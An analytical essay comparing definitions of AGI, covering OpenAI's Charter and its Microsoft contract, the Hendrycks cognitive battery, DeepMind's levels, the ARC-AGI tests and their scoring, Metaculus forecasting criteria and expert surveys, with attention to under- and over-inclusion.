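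OpenAI did not argue that Astra met the Charter definition. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported near-perfect scores on tests of mathematics, abstract puzzles and software exploits, and described the model as state of the art in professional work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) noted that the launch materials omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own measure of economically valuable work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

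Evidence about ordinary work came in the following weeks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as a colleague would be graded. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a later round that included those newer models, and none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results come from only one small research organisation, but they count against Brockman's statement if AGI must do whole jobs as well as the people who hold them. They don't count against it on more lenient readings of the Charter. His statement could therefore be true on some readings and false on others, and he did not say which he meant.

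Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, and if the panel had confirmed it, the revenue share, Microsoft's research rights and its exclusivity would have ended. In September 2026, a declaration would have had no effect on the payments or the licence. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman, the company's president, replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He would probably have spoken less freely when a fifth of OpenAI's revenue depended on the term.

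The statement had no regulatory effect either. Constantin notes that the American government's review of the model was voluntary and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities under a separate safety policy that does not depend on whether the model is AGI. The commercial effect may have been larger. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but told Information Age that OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

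The only commitment the announcement might have changed is the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. That promise applies only if the other project comes close to building AGI "before we do". If OpenAI has already built AGI, no other project can meet that condition, and the promise has lapsed.

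## Defining AGI by a battery of tests

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the work it can do. Another approach is to list the mental abilities that people have and test AI systems for each one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. They check for this with a battery, a set of tests taken together, which they adapted from the tests psychologists give to people. An AI that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI. (Some forecasting questions use much shorter batteries.)

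Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to show how far today's AI is from human-level thinking. They set economic value aside, because a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Their definition is therefore meant to cover AI systems whose mental abilities are as broad and strong as an educated adult's, whatever their effect on jobs or profits.

### The ten abilities

The battery is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The evidence for the theory is a century of test results in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and some tests are more closely related than others. For example, a large vocabulary goes with wide general knowledge more reliably than with quick reactions. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that would produce such a pattern. *A minimal dynamical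 model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the resulting theory as having three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI definition, had listed 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and turned the other ten into ten domains worth ten points each. In doing so, they merged McGrew's two knowledge abilities into one domain and split his single long-term memory ability into two, one for storing new memories and one for retrieving old ones.

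| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | infer a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
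| Long-term memory storage | recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website in August 2026, so the latest score is for a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

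Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain the same weight "to prioritize breadth". They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and some of theirs are hard to defend. Planning a sequence of actions to reach a goal and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth one point out of 100. Equal weights also make the total depend on how finely the list divides each ability. If long-term memory were a single domain, as it is on McGrew's list, GPT-5 would get 2 out of 10 for it (the average of its scores on the two current domains, 0 and 4), and its total would be 55 out of 90, or 61% instead of 57%. The Charter definition has the same weakness, since a statistician can change the result by splitting one task into two.

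### Two systems that score 90%

Suppose a battery gives equal weight to ten domains. An AI system that gets full marks in nine of them and zero for storing new memories scores 9 × 10 + 0 = 90%. A system that gets nine out of ten in every domain also scores 10 × 9 = 90%. The second system would be slightly worse than the battery's ideal at everything, while the first could learn how an office handles its invoices on Monday and remember none of it on Tuesday.

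Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so neither system qualifies, though the even system probably belongs to the target class. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery, a higher standard than a college degree. Most well-educated adults would presumably lose some points, so the 100% threshold is under-inclusive. It leaves out systems about as capable as the adults in the definition. Because the two systems have the same total score, no threshold on that score can separate them. Lowering it to 90% would admit the even system but would be over-inclusive, because it would also admit the forgetful one.

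Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights on similar grounds. An AI that scores 90% for speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it cannot retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, a condition they describe as "amnesia". They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. That is good advice for researchers, but a law or contract needs a yes or no, so its drafters would still have to combine the ten scores into a single answer.

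The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which suggests a different formula, such as the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten percentages multiplied together). The even system still gets 90%, but the forgetful system gets 0%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. However, if the forgetful system's memory score rose from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean would jump to 63%, although the system would hardly be more useful.

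Requiring a minimum score in each domain seems better. A rule that required at least 80% in all ten would accept the even system and reject the forgetful one. But it would also treat every domain as essential to general intelligence, and some aren't.

### Under-inclusion

A blind history professor would lose most of the ten points for visual processing and some of the four points for visual working memory, so her total could be lower than the forgetful system's. A colleague with severe amnesia, who remembers his education but cannot form new memories, could score at most 90%. Neither would reach 100%, and the blind professor would also fail a rule that set a minimum for each domain.

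The definition applies only to AI, so these people are not counterexamples by themselves, but they help show which abilities general intelligence requires. The professor has the mind of a well-educated adult, so an AI that had her abilities but could not see would belong to the target class, and the battery would wrongly exclude it. The colleague with amnesia is a less clear case. He can still reason and hold a conversation, but he could not learn a new job, and Hendrycks et al. regard continual learning as central to what current AI lacks. It seems right to exclude an AI with his condition from a class meant to match educated adults, even though nobody would call him unintelligent.

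AI systems that prove major theorems are a harder case. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis was among the most famous open problems in mathematics, but proving it would not raise a model's score, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics. The same model might lose points for forgetting a grocery list from the day before. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost what it had learned during a set of puzzle games when the run ended.

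Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their definition concerns human-level AI, and that well-educated adults don't prove the Riemann hypothesis. They also define other kinds of AI that they say could arrive before AGI, such as "Recursive AI", which could do all of AI research without people, and "Pandemic AI", which could design and produce dangerous pathogens. Excluding a system that does only AI research was a fault in the Charter definition, but it isn't one here, because the paper has a separate term for such a system.

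That reply works for a paper about measuring cognition, but a law that borrowed the definition to regulate dangerous AI would be badly under-inclusive. Current models are so uneven across domains that the first one to master its weakest domain would probably be far better than people in most of the others. Regulators who waited for a score of 100% would not act until a system was well past human level.

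### Over-inclusion

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions that resemble the test. To guard against this, Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write similar new ones. They also define the battery by tasks, such as recalling the plot of a film, and treat any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient evidence. Training a model on every published example would therefore not be enough to meet the definition.

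This makes the battery harder to cheat but also less exact. Anyone may administer it using the best questions available, so two graders could give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. This somewhat resembles OpenAI's expert panel, except that everyone can see what the graders are supposed to look for.

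Tools can also hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model with a large context window, which lets it take in a lot of text at once, can reread a week of conversation without having stored any of it. A model that tends to invent facts can use a search engine to find correct ones. In their view, long contexts take a lot of computation and eventually fail on work that builds up over weeks, while search does not give a model a memory of its own experience.

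Perhaps not every workaround should disqualify a system. If an AI could use its files to recall any conversation from the past year quickly and accurately, and apply what it had learned, it would be odd to deny that it had a memory just because the information was in files. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some additions, since they suggest that an added module that keeps adjusting the model could serve as long-term memory. They object to long contexts mainly because these eventually stop working, which evaluators can check by testing over longer periods.

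A deeper problem is that the tests were designed for people. If a woman remembers a shopping list the next day, a psychologist can infer something about her memory in general, because people's memories work in similar ways and decades of data show how performance on one memory task relates to performance on another. An AI may give the same answer by opening a saved note, which reveals little about whether it could learn a new procedure and apply it a month later. Even if a test result indicates an ability in people, someone has to check whether it indicates the same ability in machines.

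*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of several families of AGI definition, also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether an AI may wait for a person to prompt it. If it may, a system that solved every task on request but never started anything on its own could score 100%. It would be AGI by their definition but arguably not by OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

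### Google DeepMind's levels

Two years before this battery, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Levels of AGI* that people stop treating AGI as a single threshold. They classified AI separately by performance and generality, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. They placed the leading chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT, at the lowest general level, "emerging AGI", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

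Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* summarises the higher levels, which compare AI with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones (thinking about one's own thinking). "Competent AGI" outperforms half of these adults, "expert AGI" outperforms 90%, and "superintelligent AI" outperforms everyone. Even in a 2025 update, Morris and colleagues held that AI had reached the emerging level but not the competent one.

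Levels suit general intelligence because it comes in degrees, and they let a drafter choose the one that fits the law's purpose. A law against building AI that surpasses all humans could name the top level without affecting chatbots. But a ban on "AGI" that used this scheme's definition without specifying a level would have covered ChatGPT in 2023.

Comparing AI with skilled adults also raises the standard a great deal. In translation, AI is compared with translators, and in drafting contracts, with lawyers. Todd points out that employers hire specialists rather than random people, so this is a sensible way to judge whether AI can do a job. But no individual is better than half of all specialists across most specialities, so every well-educated adult would fall short of "competent AGI", and so could an AI that matched such a person in every respect. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem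 by testing what educated people commonly know and can do.

Other organisations use the same labels for different standards. Forrester announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached what Forrester calls the "competent AGI" stage, which requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. A system with no generality could meet that description.

DeepMind has since moved closer to the battery approach. By May 2026 it had published a classification of ten cognitive domains and launched a $200,000 hackathon for evaluations, according to Agentic Phenomenology's newsletter *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026).

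### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks measuring existing skills is the wrong approach because a developer can produce almost any single skill with enough training data, as game-playing programs show. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

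Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made from coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires no specialist knowledge, so memorising old answers should not help. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same format with harder rules. People average about 30 seconds per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test.

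Developers later found a way to train for these puzzles too. They can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct mapping of numbers to colours although the prompt had not mentioned it.

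Specialised preparation can greatly raise a program's score on a test. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 test in the 2025 contest was 24%, from a small model that NVIDIA researchers had trained on artificial puzzles. Faisal reports that the winning score in 2026 was 91.25%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, gives the average individual's score as 60%, although panels of experts solved every puzzle. The 2026 winner thus did better than the average person. Defining AGI as human-level performance on ARC-AGI-2 would be over-inclusive, because a program built for a puzzle contest need not be able to do anything else.

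ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules, the controls and the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The foundation caps the credit for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight.

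The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, which was the foundation's condition for keeping a game. Many games had six or more finishers. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

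### From under 1% to 100%

No leading model reached 1% when the test came out. Scores rose quickly during the year and depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

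The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard one keeps between moves only the notes the model chooses to write down. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every move, because the standard setup discarded its earlier reasoning and eventually its record of old moves. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

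OpenAI defends the adapted setup by arguing that its models train with these memory features and customers use them in the same way. Human testers didn't have to forget each thought after acting on it either, which supports OpenAI's argument. Chollet told The Decoder, a technology news site, that general-purpose settings are acceptable if every customer can use them, nobody developed them for the test, and developers report the settings and the cost. The foundation keeps the standard setup because it allows equal comparisons between companies, and because the foundation expects a future AGI to manage without help from a particular provider. The models' ranking can change with the setup. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

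A Duke University harness written for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as evidence that such a harness contains its designers' insight into the games they have seen.

### What passing shows

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than people did, by ARC Prize's measure of efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and acknowledges it was wrong.

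The score doesn't count reasoning between moves, so a model can reason for as long as its budget allows. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $18 a game, including the bonus for solving it. Astra acquired the skills more efficiently than people when measured by actions, but nearly 20 times less efficiently when measured by money. Whether it meets Chollet's definition, even for these games, depends on which resource "efficiently" refers to.

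The foundation does not conclude that a model that passes is AGI. It says its games, which have fixed rules and definite endings, do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also denies that success on the test proves AGI, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks. Marcus co-authored the Hendrycks definition, which counts this kind of puzzle under on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 had lost only three points in that category, so even a perfect result on these puzzles could have raised its total from 57% to at most 60%.

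Failing the test was supposed to be more informative than passing it. Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on the test, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that people could be "very confident" AGI had not arrived while the benchmark remained unsolved. Donkers treats the target class T as a subset of the systems that pass, without claiming that the two are equal. This claims much less than a definition would, but it still requires a fair setup. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test although, as OpenAI points out, it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Much of the failure came from the way the test handled the model's memory. The low score was therefore weaker evidence against GPT-5.6 Sol being AGI than Donkers suggested, though this doesn't show that it was AGI.

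In March 2026, no model was close to scoring 100% on ARC-AGI-3. If two companies had signed a contract that month defining AGI as that score, the definition would have looked precise, but by November they could have disagreed about whether it had been met. One could have cited 100% on the adapted setup, and the other 70.3% on the standard one. The contract could have named a setup, but its drafters would have had to foresee that memory settings would decide the result.

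A benchmark can also lose its purpose once models pass it. The foundation describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as a moving target that requires new tests, and Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Replacing the tests makes sense for researchers who want to find what AI still cannot do. But if a statute defined AGI as passing the foundation's latest test, a model that qualified could stop qualifying when a new test was released, even though the model had not changed.

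## Definitions of AGI in forecasting questions and surveys

A forecasting question asks when something will happen, or how likely it is, and forecasters get a score once the outcome is clear. Somebody who often had no part in writing the question decides whether the event has happened, often years later, using the question's resolution criteria. These criteria must be clear enough for a stranger to apply, because forecasters who disagree about what counts as AGI are answering different questions, and the average of their answers doesn't predict any one event.

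The last of nine forecasts in the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, was "AGI 2027", with no criteria for judging it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), asks how anyone could mark it a year later. Benaich grades the previous year's forecasts in each report, and the last ten produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The grading takes every condition of a forecast into account, not just the easiest, which isn't possible when a forecast states none.

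Letting experts decide whether AGI has arrived doesn't help much. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market on Manifold, was to pay out if "industry experts" agreed that it had been reached. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that such experts are biased, and wanted a scientifically testable definition.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" question

The forecasting website Metaculus has two well-known questions that replace the word "AGI" with a list of tests. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to pass four tests.

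| Test | Requirement | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | reliably pass a Turing test hard enough to earn silver in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | disputed; the contest has ended |
| Common sense | score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | met |
| School mathematics | reach the 75th percentile on the SAT from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | ability far exceeded; training condition unverified |
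| Video game | explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | reported as the last test left |

In a Turing test, a judge talks with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The system must also be unified, able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a mathematics problem or describe what it sees in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of four specialist programs.

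Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He counts GPT-3 as having passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, leaving only the game criterion unmet. The tally is generous on the SAT. Developers seldom disclose their training data, but a model trained on much of the web has probably read more than ten SAT exams, which would break the question's limit. A judge who applied that limit literally would have to fail GPT-4 and any model trained on similar data, even one that had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

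The other doubtful pass is the conversation test. Traders commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* cite a result in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted about five minutes. The Loebner finals were much harder. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, each of four judges questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes in every round, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. Even a bot indistinguishable from a person could miss silver by chance. Each judge would pick it as the human half the time, so its chance of fooling at least two of the four would be 1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16, or 69%.

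Judges can also identify a machine because it is too capable. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a contestant who knew the exact population of Norway would not seem very human. A developer would therefore have to train a system to hide the extent of its knowledge and to drop the stock refusals that make most commercial chatbots recognisable, and few companies have a reason to do this.

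The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019. The criterion could still be met, since it only requires a test "of the type" that would win the prize, and somebody else could organise one. Metaculus' question about the prize itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), was less flexible, and Metaculus eventually resolved it as "Ambiguous".

### The stricter question

The harder Metaculus question drops the word "weakly" and uses different tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* lists the first three as they stood in February 2026. The fourth comes from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies an older version of the question.

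| Test | Requirement | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | depends on someone organising one |
| Robotics | assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions | needs a robot |
| Knowledge | average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects | met |
| Programming | solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | benchmark little used |

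"Adversarial" means that the judges ask difficult questions to try to expose the machine. One well-designed demonstration is enough, but traders on Manifold doubted that anyone was planning a test this long, apart from one apparently due in 2029 to settle a bet by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

OpenAI reported an average of 92% on MMLU for its o1 model in 2024. The older version of the question also required at least 75% in every subject, but the 2026 text does not. Without that requirement, a system could score 92% in 56 subjects and zero in the other, and still average 90.4% (92 × 56 ÷ 57). The requirement might also exclude a system that answered every question correctly. Gema and colleagues checked MMLU in 2024 and found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so such a system could score below 75% in virology.

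Anyone can still run the APPS programming benchmark, but developers have mostly moved on to harder tests. A 2022 Metaculus question about scores on the easiest APPS problems was due to resolve in December 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026.

The question can resolve even if nobody runs all the tests. The older copy on Manifold can also resolve through a "confident credible statement" by developers that their system could pass, or through a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. This committee resembles the panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, except that the committee's criteria are public. A developer's announcement that AGI has arrived would not be enough, because the statement has to be about these four tests.

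Forecasts for the two questions have changed in different ways. The table gives the median date, before which half the forecast probability falls.

| When forecast | Weakly general | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 2070 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| December 2026 | | April 2030 |

The early figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and, for the stricter question, from the RAND Corporation's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The June 2026 figures come from Metaculus, and the latest figure comes from its *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

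Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median date for the weaker question moved eight months later, even though AI did not get worse at school mathematics and forecasters moved the date for the harder question slightly earlier. The most likely explanation is that people forecasting the weaker question now have to predict when somebody will run and document some rather old tests. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it is not what most readers want to know when they look up a date for AGI.

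### What each added test does

Each of these questions defines general AI by a conjunction, since a system has to pass every test on the list. Suppose the existing tests cover a class D and a drafter adds another test, C. The new class is D ∩ C, which can't be larger than D. It follows that

(D ∩ C) ∖ T ⊆ D ∖ T and T ∖ (D ∩ C) ⊇ T ∖ D,

where T is the target class. In words, an added test can remove systems that the definition wrongly covers but can never introduce new ones, and it can exclude systems that belong but can never bring back any that the definition already left out.

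The model car requirement can prevent over-inclusion but also cause under-inclusion. It would exclude a chatbot that might pass the other three tests because it had memorised many exam answers. It would also exclude a system that could do every office job in the country but had never controlled a robot arm. Whether excluding the second system is a mistake depends on what readers want to know. Someone worried about factory employment needs a definition that includes robotics, but an accountant planning a career probably doesn't.

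Adding more tests doesn't help if they all omit the same ability, which here is carrying out a long project. The longest conversation in either question lasts two hours, and only the car task resembles such a project. A developer could fine-tune one model on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and an Atari game, and it would count as unified because it used the same parameters for every task. That model might still be unable to run a small office for a week. A month-long assignment would test this ability far better than another quiz.

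Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms' dates for AGI are probably too early, because the platforms have to define AGI by a few verifiable achievements that are easier to reach than AGI in the broader sense. The weaker question suggests that dates can also be too late. Its tests are easy by current standards, but it requires a particular kind of contest, which may delay the date.

### Every task or every occupation

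Surveys usually describe AGI in a sentence or two that respondents have to interpret themselves, and no one needs to resolve the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) shows how much the wording can matter. It reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered a question about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

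Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents for the year by which the event would have a given probability and others for its probability by a given year, then combined the answers.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The median forecast for machines being able to do every task is 2047, but the median for every occupation is 2116, 69 years later. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, this order is wrong, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Anyone who gives even odds to machines doing every task by 2047 should give at least even odds to their doing every occupation by then.

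Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation takes longer because it also requires economic deployment. That explanation does not fit the survey, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Another possible explanation is that a job is more than a collection of tasks. Someone might believe that a machine could answer a head teacher's letters, draw up timetables and calm angry parents without believing that it could run a school, although "every task" presumably includes running a school.

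The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated dates for particular occupations, which may have made them think of the ones hardest to automate. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that scientific progress would continue without major disruption. The gap between the two forecasts therefore can't measure how much harder it is to automate occupations than tasks. It does show that someone citing expert opinion can choose between 2047 and 2116, and that the choice hardly depends on what AI can do. The dates for a 10% chance are only ten years apart, so the wording matters less to someone preparing for an early arrival.

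The name "high-level machine intelligence" has caused confusion of its own. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues say it means outperforming humans at every task. In a later chapter they give it the meaning of an older survey, in which machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and attach the 2023 results to that. "Most" and "typical" make this a far lower standard. (Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors list inconsistent terminology among the faults they had to correct.)

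In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one of its kind. The newest figures come from a smaller panel that answers questions repeatedly.

### Better than the best professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The panel forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this would happen this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

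That assumption makes the dates earlier. If an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the milestone won't arrive before 2100, a conditional median of 2050 means only a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050, which is half of the remaining 80%. The expert's unconditional median would be later.

"Every" makes the dates later instead, because AI reaches the milestone only when it beats top professionals in the last remaining occupation. Suppose there are 200 occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of beating top professionals in each by 2040. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of beating them in all 200 would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With "most" in place of "every", it would be practically certain. The true effect is smaller because the same advance in AI would help with many occupations, so the outcomes are not independent. But one occupation that depends on years of personal trust could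 still delay the milestone by a decade after AI had surpassed professionals in all the others.

How restrictive "every" is depends on details that summaries report differently. Lee describes the milestone as surpassing the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. If the 90% applies to the work within each occupation, the system still has to meet the threshold in every occupation. If it applies to non-physical work as a whole, a few jobs that are hard to automate can't delay the milestone, and "every" has little effect on the date. The cost limit can delay the milestone on either reading, because a system that outperformed the best tax lawyers at ten times their fees would not qualify.

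The wording probably doesn't account for everything. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress, superforecasters more so. The panel also answered before the advances of the summer and autumn. The institute could isolate the effect of "every" only by asking a comparable group the same question with "most". Grace and colleagues made a similar comparison, perhaps unintentionally, with tasks and occupations.

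### What policymakers can do with the dates

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: a system with the ability exists, people use it widely, and it affects the economy or national security. American factories, for example, became more productive only two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

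Experts also disagree about events with much clearer definitions. In a 2025 survey that the review cites, a quarter of experts thought it at least 81% likely that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of mathematical problems) by 2040, and another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026. A clearer definition of "solve" would not have resolved the disagreement between the two groups, although the question would still need a rule for proofs that a mathematician helped guide.

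Definitions also affected policy advice in wargames that RAND ran in 2024. Sarma and colleagues briefly report that players' recommendations "varied dramatically" with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The finding doesn't show how much of the variation came from the definition. The two factors are also connected, because a player who sets a lower standard for AGI will usually expect it sooner.

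Forecasters can reply that they don't need to know what AGI really is. A consumer price index is useful even though its basket of goods is somewhat arbitrary, as long as the basket stays much the same. Likewise, a stable list of tests can show whether expectations are changing even if passing them isn't the same as being generally intelligent. Nyāya philosophers took this diagnostic view of definition, and the forecasts provide evidence for it. The median for the stricter Metaculus question moved from about 2070 to 2030 in under seven years, and both dates in Grace and colleagues' survey moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, so people with very different definitions in mind came to expect faster progress.

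The reply works less well for the dates themselves, because readers can mistake a forecast about a proxy for a forecast about AGI. The Decoder's headline, for example, presented a forecast about four tests as one about "human-like AI". The reply also depends on the questions staying the same, but Metaculus changed one test, and another refers to a contest that no longer exists.

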